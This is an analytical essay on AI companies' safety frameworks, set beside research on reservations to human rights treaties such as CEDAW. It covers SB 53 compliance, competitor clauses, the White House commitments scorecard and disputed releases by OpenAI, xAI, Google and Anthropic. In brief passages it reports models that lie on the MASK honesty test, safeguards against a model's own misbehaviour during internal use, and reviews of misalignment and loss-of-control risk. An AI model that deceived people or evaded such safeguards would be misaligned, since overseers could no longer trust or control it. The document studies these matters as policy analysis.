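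Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the new Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

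The two documents differ in scope. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. It sorts models into capability tiers and describes safeguards, model weight protection and incident response. The voluntary policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, but it has one for automated AI research, as well as Risk Reports and commitments to delay that depend on competitors. Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework mentions none of those three.

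The legal and voluntary documents also differ in what counts as a catastrophe. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of society, and leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The legal document would therefore cover an attack that killed 60 people, but that attack might fall well short of the harm the voluntary policy addresses.

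In some respects the voluntary policy is stricter than SB 53. Anthropic promises to publish any change on or before the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 allows 30 days. The company also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, and staff can report violations anonymously. None of these commitments exposes it to a fine, and a company may find it easier to make ambitious promises that no Attorney General will enforce in court.

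Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law would ensure such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Within ten weeks it had abandoned its promise to pause, though it did so openly, publishing the new policy and its reasons. That promise was in the voluntary document, and the legal duties were already in a separate one, so the change probably did little to reduce the company's liability. Fear of enforcement better explains why Anthropic wrote two documents than why it weakened the voluntary one.

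OpenAI took longer to separate its texts. According to Controlplane Labs, an unsigned blog, the company had published its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, and in February 2026 critics disputed whether a new model's release had followed it. Less than four months later, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI may have learned from the dispute that making an ambitious document legally enforceable is dangerous, but the approaching EU deadline explains the timing equally well.

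OpenAI's legal framework is firmer on the most important point than Hill's argument would suggest. OpenAI writes that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless further measures sufficiently reduce it. Only the voluntary Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards because of a rival. If fear of liability produced such clauses, one would expect to find them in the enforceable document.

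But OpenAI kept discretion in other ways. The rule covers deployment and doesn't promise equally explicitly to stop training. The company decides which risks are acceptable and uses a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It "may" seek advice from outside experts. Its tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory", and it has yet to develop a full set for harmful manipulation. At least seven times, it qualifies what it will do with "where appropriate", "as appropriate" or a close variant. A competitor clause adds little to a promise that is already this flexible. Still, such hedging was common in voluntary frameworks in 2025, so the law cannot be its only cause.

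OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the legal framework and decides which are necessary. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the voluntary policy, and the board approves them.

More broadly, the texts published after January 2026 are also longer but have modest force. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but judged that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. The law seems to have expanded what companies describe more than what they promise.

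Keeping a voluntary policy separate from a legal one has much the same effect as the American declaration on the covenant: the promise stays public, but the most obvious enforcer loses the power to enforce it. The separation may be less complete than under the declaration, however, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and an Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy fits that description. OpenAI has made this argument easier by stating that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and by referring readers of the legal one to the voluntary one for details of how it governs deployment. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

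### Liability or competition?

Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause because of competition. It fears that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in front, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. The timing and content of competitor clauses fit its explanation. The clauses spread before SB 53 existed, and they relax safeguards when a rival behaves badly, not when a regulator becomes stricter.

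Companies have little reason to announce that they weakened a promise to avoid being sued, so their silence about liability does not show whether it was a motive. Competition and liability can also work together, since competition makes a promise harder to keep and a law then makes it riskier to leave the promise in place. GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

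The most useful comparison is between two documents from the same company, because the company faces the same competition in both cases but different legal risks. Comparing paragraphs of one treaty that a single state has ratified works the same way. The evidence so far suggests that competition explains competitor clauses, since OpenAI keeps its clause in the voluntary text, and that liability explains why companies have separate legal texts at all. But two companies are a small sample, and regulators might object to a competitor clause in a legal document, which would keep it out even if the company wanted it.

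The kinds of promise that companies weaken would also help show whether liability or competition is the cause. A promise to finish an internal review within a fixed number of days matters little to rivals, but a missed deadline is easy to prove in court. If companies begin to remove promises like that from their legal frameworks, liability is the more likely cause. Competition is more likely if they keep the procedural promises but soften promises to delay a model.

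New laws in New York and Illinois will soon test whether companies promise less when their promises can be enforced. Enforcement will become more likely in January 2027 and again when the Illinois audits begin in 2028, but competition between the companies will not change on those dates. If several companies promise less in their legally required documents just before either date, without similar changes to their voluntary policies, that would be good evidence that they write with enforcement in mind. Another test will come when a company's revenue passes $500 million, because it will then face stricter duties while its rivals' duties stay the same. If the leading developers agreed to slow down together and Anthropic then restored its promise to pause, with SB 53 still in force, competition would have been the main obstacle to that promise.

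## Do states that file reservations comply less?

States that file reservations to the main treaty on women's rights improve less afterwards than states that join without them, but this doesn't show that the reservations hold them back. Governments choose whether to file reservations, and those that do may have been less willing to change from the start. Political scientists call a gap that arises this way a selection effect, and it can be large even when reservations have no effect.

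Suppose 200 states join a treaty. Half are willing to change and will improve by 10 points on a rights scale. The other half are unwilling and will improve by 2. Filing a reservation does not affect how much a state improves, but 20 percent of the willing states and 60 percent of the unwilling ones file one.

| | Willing states | Unwilling states | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reservations | 20 | 60 | 4.0 |
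| Without reservations | 80 | 40 | 7.3 |

The reserving states average 4.0 points, or (20 × 10 + 60 × 2) ÷ 80, while the others average 7.3, or (80 × 10 + 40 × 2) ÷ 120. The whole gap arises because 60 of the 80 reserving states are in the 2-point group, compared with 40 of the 120 others.

If researchers could compare equally willing states, the gap would vanish. They cannot observe willingness directly, so they control for things that tend to go with it, such as democracy. Suppose 80 of the willing states and 20 of the unwilling ones are democracies, and that within each group democracies reserve as often as non-democracies. Among democracies, reserving states then improve by 6.6 points and the rest by 9.1. Among non-democracies, the figures are 2.6 and 4.7. Even this fairly good control removes only about a third of the false gap.

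Selection can also make reservations seem to help. If conscientious governments file more reservations, as Neumayer's comparison of six treaties suggests, the percentages in the example might be reversed, with reserving states improving by 8.0 points and the others by 4.7.

Another problem is that some states reform before they join a treaty. Liechtenstein amended its constitution on gender equality in 1992, in anticipation of ratifying the women's rights treaty in 1995. Such a state has less need for reservations but also less left to improve afterwards, which makes states without reservations look worse than they are.

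"Comply" is ambiguous here too. A state that has validly excluded a rule on marriage can keep an unequal marriage law without breaking the treaty. Most of the research measures how well women are treated, not whether states have kept the promises they made.

### The women's convention

The women's convention, formally the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, or CEDAW, took effect in 1981 and covers politics, education, work, law and family life. Reservations to it are unusually common. In *International Human Rights Treaty to Change Social Patterns*, Cho (2010) counted 148 reservations by 62 of its 186 members, compared with 80 by 52 of the 173 members of the convention against racial discrimination.

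The most direct evidence comes from *The Three R's of CEDAW Commitment* (Kreutzer and Mitchell 2024), which uses yearly data on states from 1981 to 2019. It draws on a school of legal thought in which a reservation's effect depends on whether other states accept it, not on whether it passes the object and purpose test. On this view, even a reservation to a central article can reduce what a state owes and so weaken the treaty's influence on it. Kreutzer and Mitchell therefore expected states that ratified with reservations to improve less than states that ratified without them, and their results supported this.

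The main analysis measured women's rights with ratings from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to assess countries' institutions. The study also used CIRIGHTS, which scores what governments do in practice from reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, but its series on social rights starts in 2005, too late for most of the period. For social rights, the two measures have a correlation of only 0.53, so each accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the other. A different measure might therefore have given a different answer on social rights.

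Kreutzer and Mitchell took account of war, population, wealth, democracy, legal tradition and the strength of women's organisations. They also recorded whether a state had joined the treaty's Optional Protocol, which lets individuals complain to the committee that monitors the treaty. Their results held when they separately marked reservations that states had labelled as declarations.

These controls reduce the selection problem but don't solve it, for the reason the example with democracies illustrates. One of the controls could also hide part of the treaty's effect. If joining without reservations strengthens women's organisations, which then win reforms, a model that holds those organisations' strength constant won't count those reforms as an effect of the treaty.

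The two researchers also used Heckman selection models, which deal with selection more directly. One equation estimates how likely each state is to enter the group under study, and a second uses this estimate to correct the comparison of outcomes. The correction is most convincing when some factor affects whether states enter the group but has no other effect on the outcome.

Correcting for which states ratify would not remove the false gap of 3.3 points, because all 200 states in the example have ratified. The model would have to correct for which states file reservations. That would require a factor that leads states to file them but doesn't otherwise affect women's rights, which is hard to find. Religion, legal tradition and the strength of the courts all influence whether a state files reservations, but each can also affect women's rights directly.

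In one supplementary model, Kreutzer and Mitchell found that more democratic countries were more likely to ratify the convention and less likely to attach reservations. This suggests that reluctant states reserve more here, as they do in the table, so some of the gap they found probably reflects which states filed reservations. Their evidence firmly supports the claim that a reservation predicts less improvement, which is narrower than their conclusion that reservations harm the convention's success.

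### Studies that find little or no difference

Cho studied 126 countries from 1981 to 2007 and placed each on a scale of commitment:

- 0: the state has not signed
- 1: it has signed but not ratified
- 2: it has ratified with reservations to Article 2 or Article 16, or with a general reservation based on religious or domestic law
- 3: it has ratified with reservations only to other articles
- 4: it has ratified without reservations

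Article 2 requires states to put equality into their constitutions and laws, and Article 16 covers marriage and the family. The committee that monitors the convention regards these two articles as the treaty's core.

In Cho's first estimates, states with higher commitment to the women's convention had slightly better social and political rights for women. But states that already treat women well can more easily join without reservations, so good rights might lead to commitment rather than result from it. To account for this, Cho used states' commitments to the conventions on torture and genocide to predict their commitment to the women's convention. The link to social rights then disappeared, and the link to political rights remained in only one of two versions of the test.

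This method assumes that whatever leads a state to join the torture convention without reservations affects women's rights only through the state's commitment to the women's convention. That assumption is doubtful because a generally liberal government would probably accept the torture convention in full and also improve women's rights for reasons unrelated to either treaty.

The one result that held in all of Cho's tests was that commitment was associated with better social rights for women in countries at or above the midpoint of a scale from full autocracy to full democracy. The effect was small. In the most democratic countries, moving up one step on the commitment scale raised the chance of the top score for social rights by about 0.04 percentage points. That estimate already controls for the previous year's score, which accounts for most of what stays the same from year to year.

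Cho's results are weaker evidence about reservations than they first seem, because the scale treats the step from not signing to signing as equal to the step from reserving against a core article to reserving against a minor one. If ratifying had no effect but reservations did harm, or the other way round, a single estimate for the whole scale could not separate the two effects.

Another analysis of the convention found that joining it improved women's political rights most, improved their social rights somewhat less and left their economic rights unchanged. Weighting each ratification by how serious the state's reservations were barely changed these results. The weights came from the political scientist Todd Landman, who penalised reservations to five articles and gave Article 2 extra weight.

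A measure of commitment that discounted ratifications with reservations to central articles did not show a clearly stronger effect than one that counted every ratification equally. It should have if such reservations made the convention ineffective. This is the best evidence that reservations matter little, but it does not directly compare states with and without reservations, so it could easily miss a moderate difference.

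Abortion law offers evidence on the other side. Earlier research had found that ratifying the convention did little to explain which countries liberalised their abortion laws. Hunt and Gruszczynski (2018), in *The Ratification of CEDAW and the Liberalization of Abortion Laws*, pointed out that only six states had not ratified, so comparing members with non-members reveals almost nothing. When they grouped states by the terms on which they had joined, including conditions on ratification and membership of the Optional Protocol, states with stronger commitments had more liberal laws. However, the convention's text does not mention abortion, so this is an indirect test of compliance. Their levels of commitment also combine two choices, whether to ratify without conditions and whether to accept the additional scrutiny of the Optional Protocol.

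### Do treaties change what states do?

Reservations can weaken a treaty's effect on a state only if the treaty has one. Researchers have debated whether treaties change states' behavior for longer than they have studied reservations. The debate is again about selection, since the states that join a treaty may be the ones that would have complied without it.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. Once she accounted for other influences, such as war and economic development, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than expected. Ratification was not reliably associated with better practice for any treaty,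 except apparently among full democracies.

Hathaway's explanation is that governments get credit for the position they take by ratifying, and this credit can reduce the pressure for difficult reform where few people check whether they comply. She also offered two less troubling explanations: countries with worse records may be more inclined to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

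If Hathaway's explanation is right, some ratifications without reservations mean little, as Hill's findings also suggest. A simple comparison of states with and without reservations would then understate the harm reservations do, because the group without them would include governments with no intention of complying.

In her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, the political scientist Beth Simmons divided governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers value a treaty and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers join to get credit for joining. The third group shares the treaty's values but stays out, often because their own institutions make joining difficult. Reservations could let some of this last group join by excluding the provisions that keep them out. If so, some reserving states are sincere governments that would otherwise not have joined, and it is fairer to compare their behavior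 with how they would have behaved outside the treaty.

Evidence from outside human rights shows how much the answer can depend on method. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, a country promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000, Simmons found that governments accepting this duty were significantly less likely to impose such restrictions, even after she controlled for the obvious reasons they might have for doing so. Hathaway noted that compliance with Article VIII is easy to check, unlike compliance with most human rights treaties.

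Jana von Stein re-examined Article VIII in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), using a method that also accounted for unobserved reasons why governments accept the duty. She found that the commitment itself had little effect. The governments that accepted it were largely those that would have kept payments free anyway.

Yonatan Lupu addressed the same problem for human rights treaties in 2013. He used each state's record across many treaties to estimate how readily it makes commitments, then compared members of a treaty with similar states that had not joined. Joining the women's convention improved women's rights, but joining the civil and political rights covenant or the torture convention had no significant effect. The women's convention therefore seems to have some effect that reservations could weaken.

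Nobody appears to have measured how reservations affect compliance outside human rights treaties. Reservations are very rare in economic and environmental agreements, and states that want flexibility in areas such as labour and arms control tend to get it in other ways.

### Shallow promises

States often comply with treaties because the ones they write require little more than they would have done anyway. In the early 1990s, one group of scholars observed that states mostly keep their regulatory agreements even though enforcement is weak, and concluded that failures call for help and better management rather than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion, which they considered "dangerously contaminated by endogeneity and selection problems".

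A treaty's depth of cooperation is the distance between what it requires and what states would do without it. Suppose ten states would each cut a pollutant by 10 percent with no treaty. A treaty that requires a cut of 8 percent gets full compliance and achieves nothing. Under a treaty that requires 30 percent, four states might reach the target while six manage only 20 percent. Compliance is 40 percent, but the average cut is 24 percent, 14 points more than without a treaty.

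Downs and colleagues argued that states need enforcement when agreements are deep, because each state then has more to gain by cheating. Later data from a set of multilateral environmental agreements fit this argument, showing a correlation of 0.74 between depth and strength of enforcement. Selection could again explain part of this correlation, since states that trust one another less may insist on enforcement whatever the depth.

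A reservation reduces what a treaty requires of the state that files it. Suppose a treaty has twenty provisions, and two states each satisfy twelve of them when they join. The first state files reservations to the remaining eight and changes nothing. The second joins without reservations and carries out three more provisions over ten years.

| | With eight reservations | Without reservations |
|---|---|---|
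| Provisions accepted | 12 | 20 |
| Provisions satisfied after ten years | 12 | 15 |
| Compliance with what the state accepted | 100% | 75% |
| Provisions gained since joining | 0 | 3 |

The state without reservations breaks five promises and the reserving state breaks none, even though only the state without reservations has done anything because of the treaty. Reserving states may well comply more than others if compliance is measured by broken promises. The evidence that they do worse is about how much their treatment of women improves.

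### Which article a state excludes

The number of reservations a country has to the women's convention is a poor guide to their effect, because reservations vary so much in substance. The United Kingdom, Syria and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries with more than five reservations in Cho's count. Mauritania had one general reservation, which rejected any part of the convention contrary to Islamic law. A researcher who counted reservations would have ranked Mauritania among the more committed members.

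About a quarter of the 148 reservations concerned Article 29, on settling disputes between states. The United Nations' *Declarations, Reservations and Objections to CEDAW* lists China and Cuba as reserving only against that article. China said it was not bound by the paragraph that could take a dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. Its reservation affects who can bring a case against China but removes none of its duties to women. North Korea excluded the same paragraph and two others with direct consequences at home. One requires states to change or abolish laws and customs that discriminate against women, and the other gives women equal rights with men over their children's nationality.

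Kreutzer and Mitchell found this difference across the whole membership. States with worse records on women's rights tended to reserve against the articles most central to the convention's success, while states with better records tended to reserve against procedural or less central ones. Kreutzer and Mitchell count Articles 2, 7, 9, 16 and 29 as core. An average of 29 states reserved against each of these, compared with 7 for each of the other articles that drew any reservations. Article 29 is an odd choice, because it is procedural and the monitoring committee names only Articles 2 and 16 as core. But including it would tend to weaken the contrast between the two groups of states, so it probably does not explain the pattern.

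Muslim-majority countries also account for a disproportionate share of the reservations to Articles 2 and 16. By Cho's count, they made up about a fifth of the members but 12 of the 19 with reservations to Article 2 and 18 of the 33 with reservations to Article 16. Many cited a conflict with Islamic law. Part of any link between these reservations and slow progress may therefore come from long-standing family law that would have been hard to change with or without a reservation.

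An observer can therefore learn more from a reservation's content than from its existence. Reservations to central articles are a sign of a poor record and probably of slower improvement, but reservations about arbitration are not. It is unproven that reservations themselves slow improvement, and the small effect of Landman's weights is evidence against their slowing it by much.

Researchers could test this better by comparing subjects within one country, much as Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky compared paragraphs. But if a state had reserved against the rule on nationality and only its nationality law stayed unchanged, the cause could still be resistance to that reform rather than the reservation. A withdrawn reservation would be more informative, provided the law changed after the withdrawal rather than before it. Kreutzer's dataset, presented in *Introducing the CEDAW ROCS dataset* (2024),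 makes such tests easier. It records signatures, ratifications, reservations, objections and withdrawals for each country and year from 1979 to 2022.

### Two lessons for AI commitments

For AI companies, this research suggests looking first at which promise an exception limits. An exception to the promise to hold back a dangerous model deserves more concern than several exceptions about the format of reports. This inference assumes that companies, like states, make exceptions to the promises they least want to be bound by. It would fail if companies wrote exceptions mainly on legal advice or copied them from one another, because the choice of which promises to limit would then reveal little about a company's intentions.

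Procedural exceptions may also matter more for AI than for treaties. China's reservation on disputes changes little for women in China, partly because states rarely sue one another over human rights and the monitoring committee still examines China's reports. An AI company's published test results, however, may be the only way outsiders can discover that it has broken a promise. An exception to its promise to publish those results could therefore weaken its other promises.

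The research also gives reason to distrust raw compliance rates. Suppose two companies each test new models for two weeks. One promises to keep testing for two weeks and does, so it has a perfect record. The other promises eight weeks but tests for only six. It breaks its promise with every model, even though it tests each one for three times as long as before.

A better measure would compare what a company does after making a promise with what it would have done otherwise. That can be estimated from the company's own earlier practice or from the practice of similar companies that made no such promise. Selection can bias both estimates, since a company may announce a promise just when it was about to change anyway, as Liechtenstein did with its constitution. This problem is greatest for promises that companies write for themselves and smaller for duties that a legislature imposes.

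## Have AI companies kept promises that carry exceptions?

By the end of 2024, there was public evidence that sixteen AI companies had done about half of what they had promised the White House. The figures don't show whether companies kept promises with exceptions less often than those without. Disputes over individual models are better evidence of what companies do when a promise becomes inconvenient. In those disputes, companies have mostly relied on a narrow reading of the promise or on their own judgement of the model, and seldom on a written exception.

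### The scorecard for the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

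The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. The results for single indicators varied even more:

| Promise | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
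| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test models against every listed type of risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The easiest promises to keep were close to what companies would have done anyway. A company that sells a model has to tell customers what it can do, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on that indicator to market forces.

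Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen got no points for it, and the average was 17 percent. (The study's results section also gives 22.9 percent, but that can't be right. No company met more than two of the three indicators, so with eleven zeros the average could not exceed 21 percent.)

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company that protects its model weights well but discloses nothing about it scores zero for weight security. Companies have more reason to keep details secret for security than for most of the other commitments, although at least one company documented each of the security measures.

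The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. They are also the six companies whose safety frameworks refer to competitors. This is mild evidence for the charitable account of exceptions, but these companies are among the largest and publish the most, which would raise their scores whatever their motives.

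### Did companies keep hedged promises less often?

The promise to watermark AI-generated content was the best-kept commitment and one of the most heavily hedged. Companies averaged 92 percent on it. Half of them make no audio or image models, so they met most of it without doing anything, but even the eight that do averaged 84 percent.

An exception can improve a company's record without changing what the company does, just as a reservation can for a state, so this doesn't show that hedging is harmless. Wang and colleagues also left the pledge's largest exception, the one for less powerful models, out of their scoring. They judged each company on its flagship model, whichever version of the text it had signed, so a company could lose points for a promise that, read strictly, did not cover its model.

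Vague wording had no consistent effect either. One sentence of the pledge commits companies "generally" to protecting children and to empowering their trust and safety teams, among other things. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. But only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

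A proper test would label each of the 30 indicators as hedged or plain before looking at the scores, and then compare the two groups within each company. Wang and colleagues have published all 480 scores, so this could be done. The comparison would need to allow for the fact that hedged promises may also be harder to keep.

There is less evidence on the Seoul commitments of 2024. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that outside assessments of companies' compliance with their frameworks were still limited. The simplest Seoul promise, to publish a framework, left little room for interpretation, but some companies still broke it. METR's list shows that six of the twenty signatories had not published one, and xAI published a complete one in August 2025, six months after its own deadline.

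### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most advanced coding model and the first that it rated High in cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework calls for models with that rating to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour during large-scale internal use. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

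In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision. Two critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear and contained no such condition.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own initiative. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. The lack of a test doesn't matter on the critics' reading, since the safeguards are required anyway. On OpenAI's reading, the company can't establish that the safeguards are required until it has a good test, so they remain optional in the meantime.

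The critics have the better argument. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerously autonomous has a reason to take precautions. OpenAI also wrote the text, and courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer.

OpenAI's reading prevailed in practice, because the model was already out and no independent body could have settled the dispute before the release. Gallagher reports no penalty. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework in September 2025, so it had not yet replaced the disputed wording. OpenAI relied on wording that was vague, or that it claimed was vague, rather than on the framework's written exceptions, and got the same freedom that an exception would have given it.

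### Promises that failed without an exception

xAI had an unusually plain rule. Its August 2025 framework said that the company could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

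The framework's number was precise, but xAI avoided being held to it by arguing about which models it covered. The argument is also weak, because coding models often act on a user's behalf with little supervision. Gallagher points out that losing control of such a model may be more likely, not less.

The dispute over Google involved a looser condition. Google promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher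 to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If she is right, Google misreported which model it had released, and the vague condition hardly mattered. Otherwise, the case depends on whether more than doubling a score is a "material increase", and it would be odd to say that it isn't.

Gallagher works with the Midas Project, which looks for violations of company safety policies. Her cases can show how promises fail but not how often, because a watchdog has nothing to report when a release follows the rules.

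Companies can also break a promise without noticing, and without using an exception or a clever reading. Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its past estimate of the risk as a result. The public learned of the failure from a report that Anthropic's own policy requires, which supports having reporting duties even when the other promises are soft.

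### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, or be expected to double, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by the company's measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would mean improving about 81-fold in a year.

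The company's public position changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| 8 July | A revised threshold, which a constant or slowing pace cannot meet, however much AI contributes |
| 14 August | A Risk Report that puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 26 October | A prospectus for investors, warning that the company might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
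| 2 November | An amendment admitting that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | A report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judges not to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | A second amendment, which says that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the first concerns a single model, while the second is based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

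The results of an outside investigation by METR came out between the two amendments. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

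Even an exact figure would not have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made before AI contributed much, and METR's baseline period may have been slower than that. If Anthropic had progressed 20 percent faster than the baseline in an earlier period, a pace of 1.9 times the baseline would be only about 1.6 times the pace of that earlier period. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

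METR also criticised the August Risk Report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and included the statement "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

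METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The criticism is therefore about candour, and there is no good evidence that Anthropic concealed a crossing. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, made a related complaint that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

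Here a written exception, Anthropic's right to redact, did keep most of METR's strongest evidence from the public, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, since spreading the methods could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. But because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check a finding on which several of Anthropic's promises depend.

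### What the finding required of Anthropic

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its policy calls for the security and monitoring work listed as the company's own plans. The stronger duties are an outside review of its Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, a delay. It is unclear whether the November finding triggered either duty.

Anthropic's policy requires the review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable only "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold". The duty thus depends on a conclusion about a model, whereas the November finding was a forecast about the company's pace. Anthropic could say that it has met the threshold but still has no highly capable model for a report to cover. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the policy's purpose, since the policy also says that the threshold is meant to define which models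 are highly capable. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, will show which reading Anthropic adopts.

The same wording meant that Anthropic did not have to commission an outside review of its August report, because it had not concluded that the July models had crossed the threshold. If they had in fact crossed it, the report would have been the kind that most needs such a review. Anthropic arranged reviews anyway, but partly on weaker terms than the policy sets for compulsory ones. A compulsory reviewer must keep confidential information secret but is otherwise free to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

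The possible duty to delay comes from the scenario in which Anthropic is in the lead. This requires that Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and that there is clear evidence no competitor will soon have one too. A forecast of rapid progress could satisfy the first condition. By Zinner's description, Anthropic did not place itself in this scenario in any of the three versions of the prospectus. It said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

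The second condition probably fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI has said about its own research, which suggests that at least one rival is not far behind. The condition would be hard to satisfy even if Anthropic were ahead. Anthropic redacts the data that would reveal its pace, and if its rivals are equally secretive, it can't have clear evidence about theirs.

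So this case depended on judgement at nearly every step. Anthropic judged that it had met the threshold, and it also judges whether any model is highly capable and whether rivals are close. It deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met, since it could have waited for more data. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted that a company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic revised the threshold in July, but four months later it declared that it had met the revised one.

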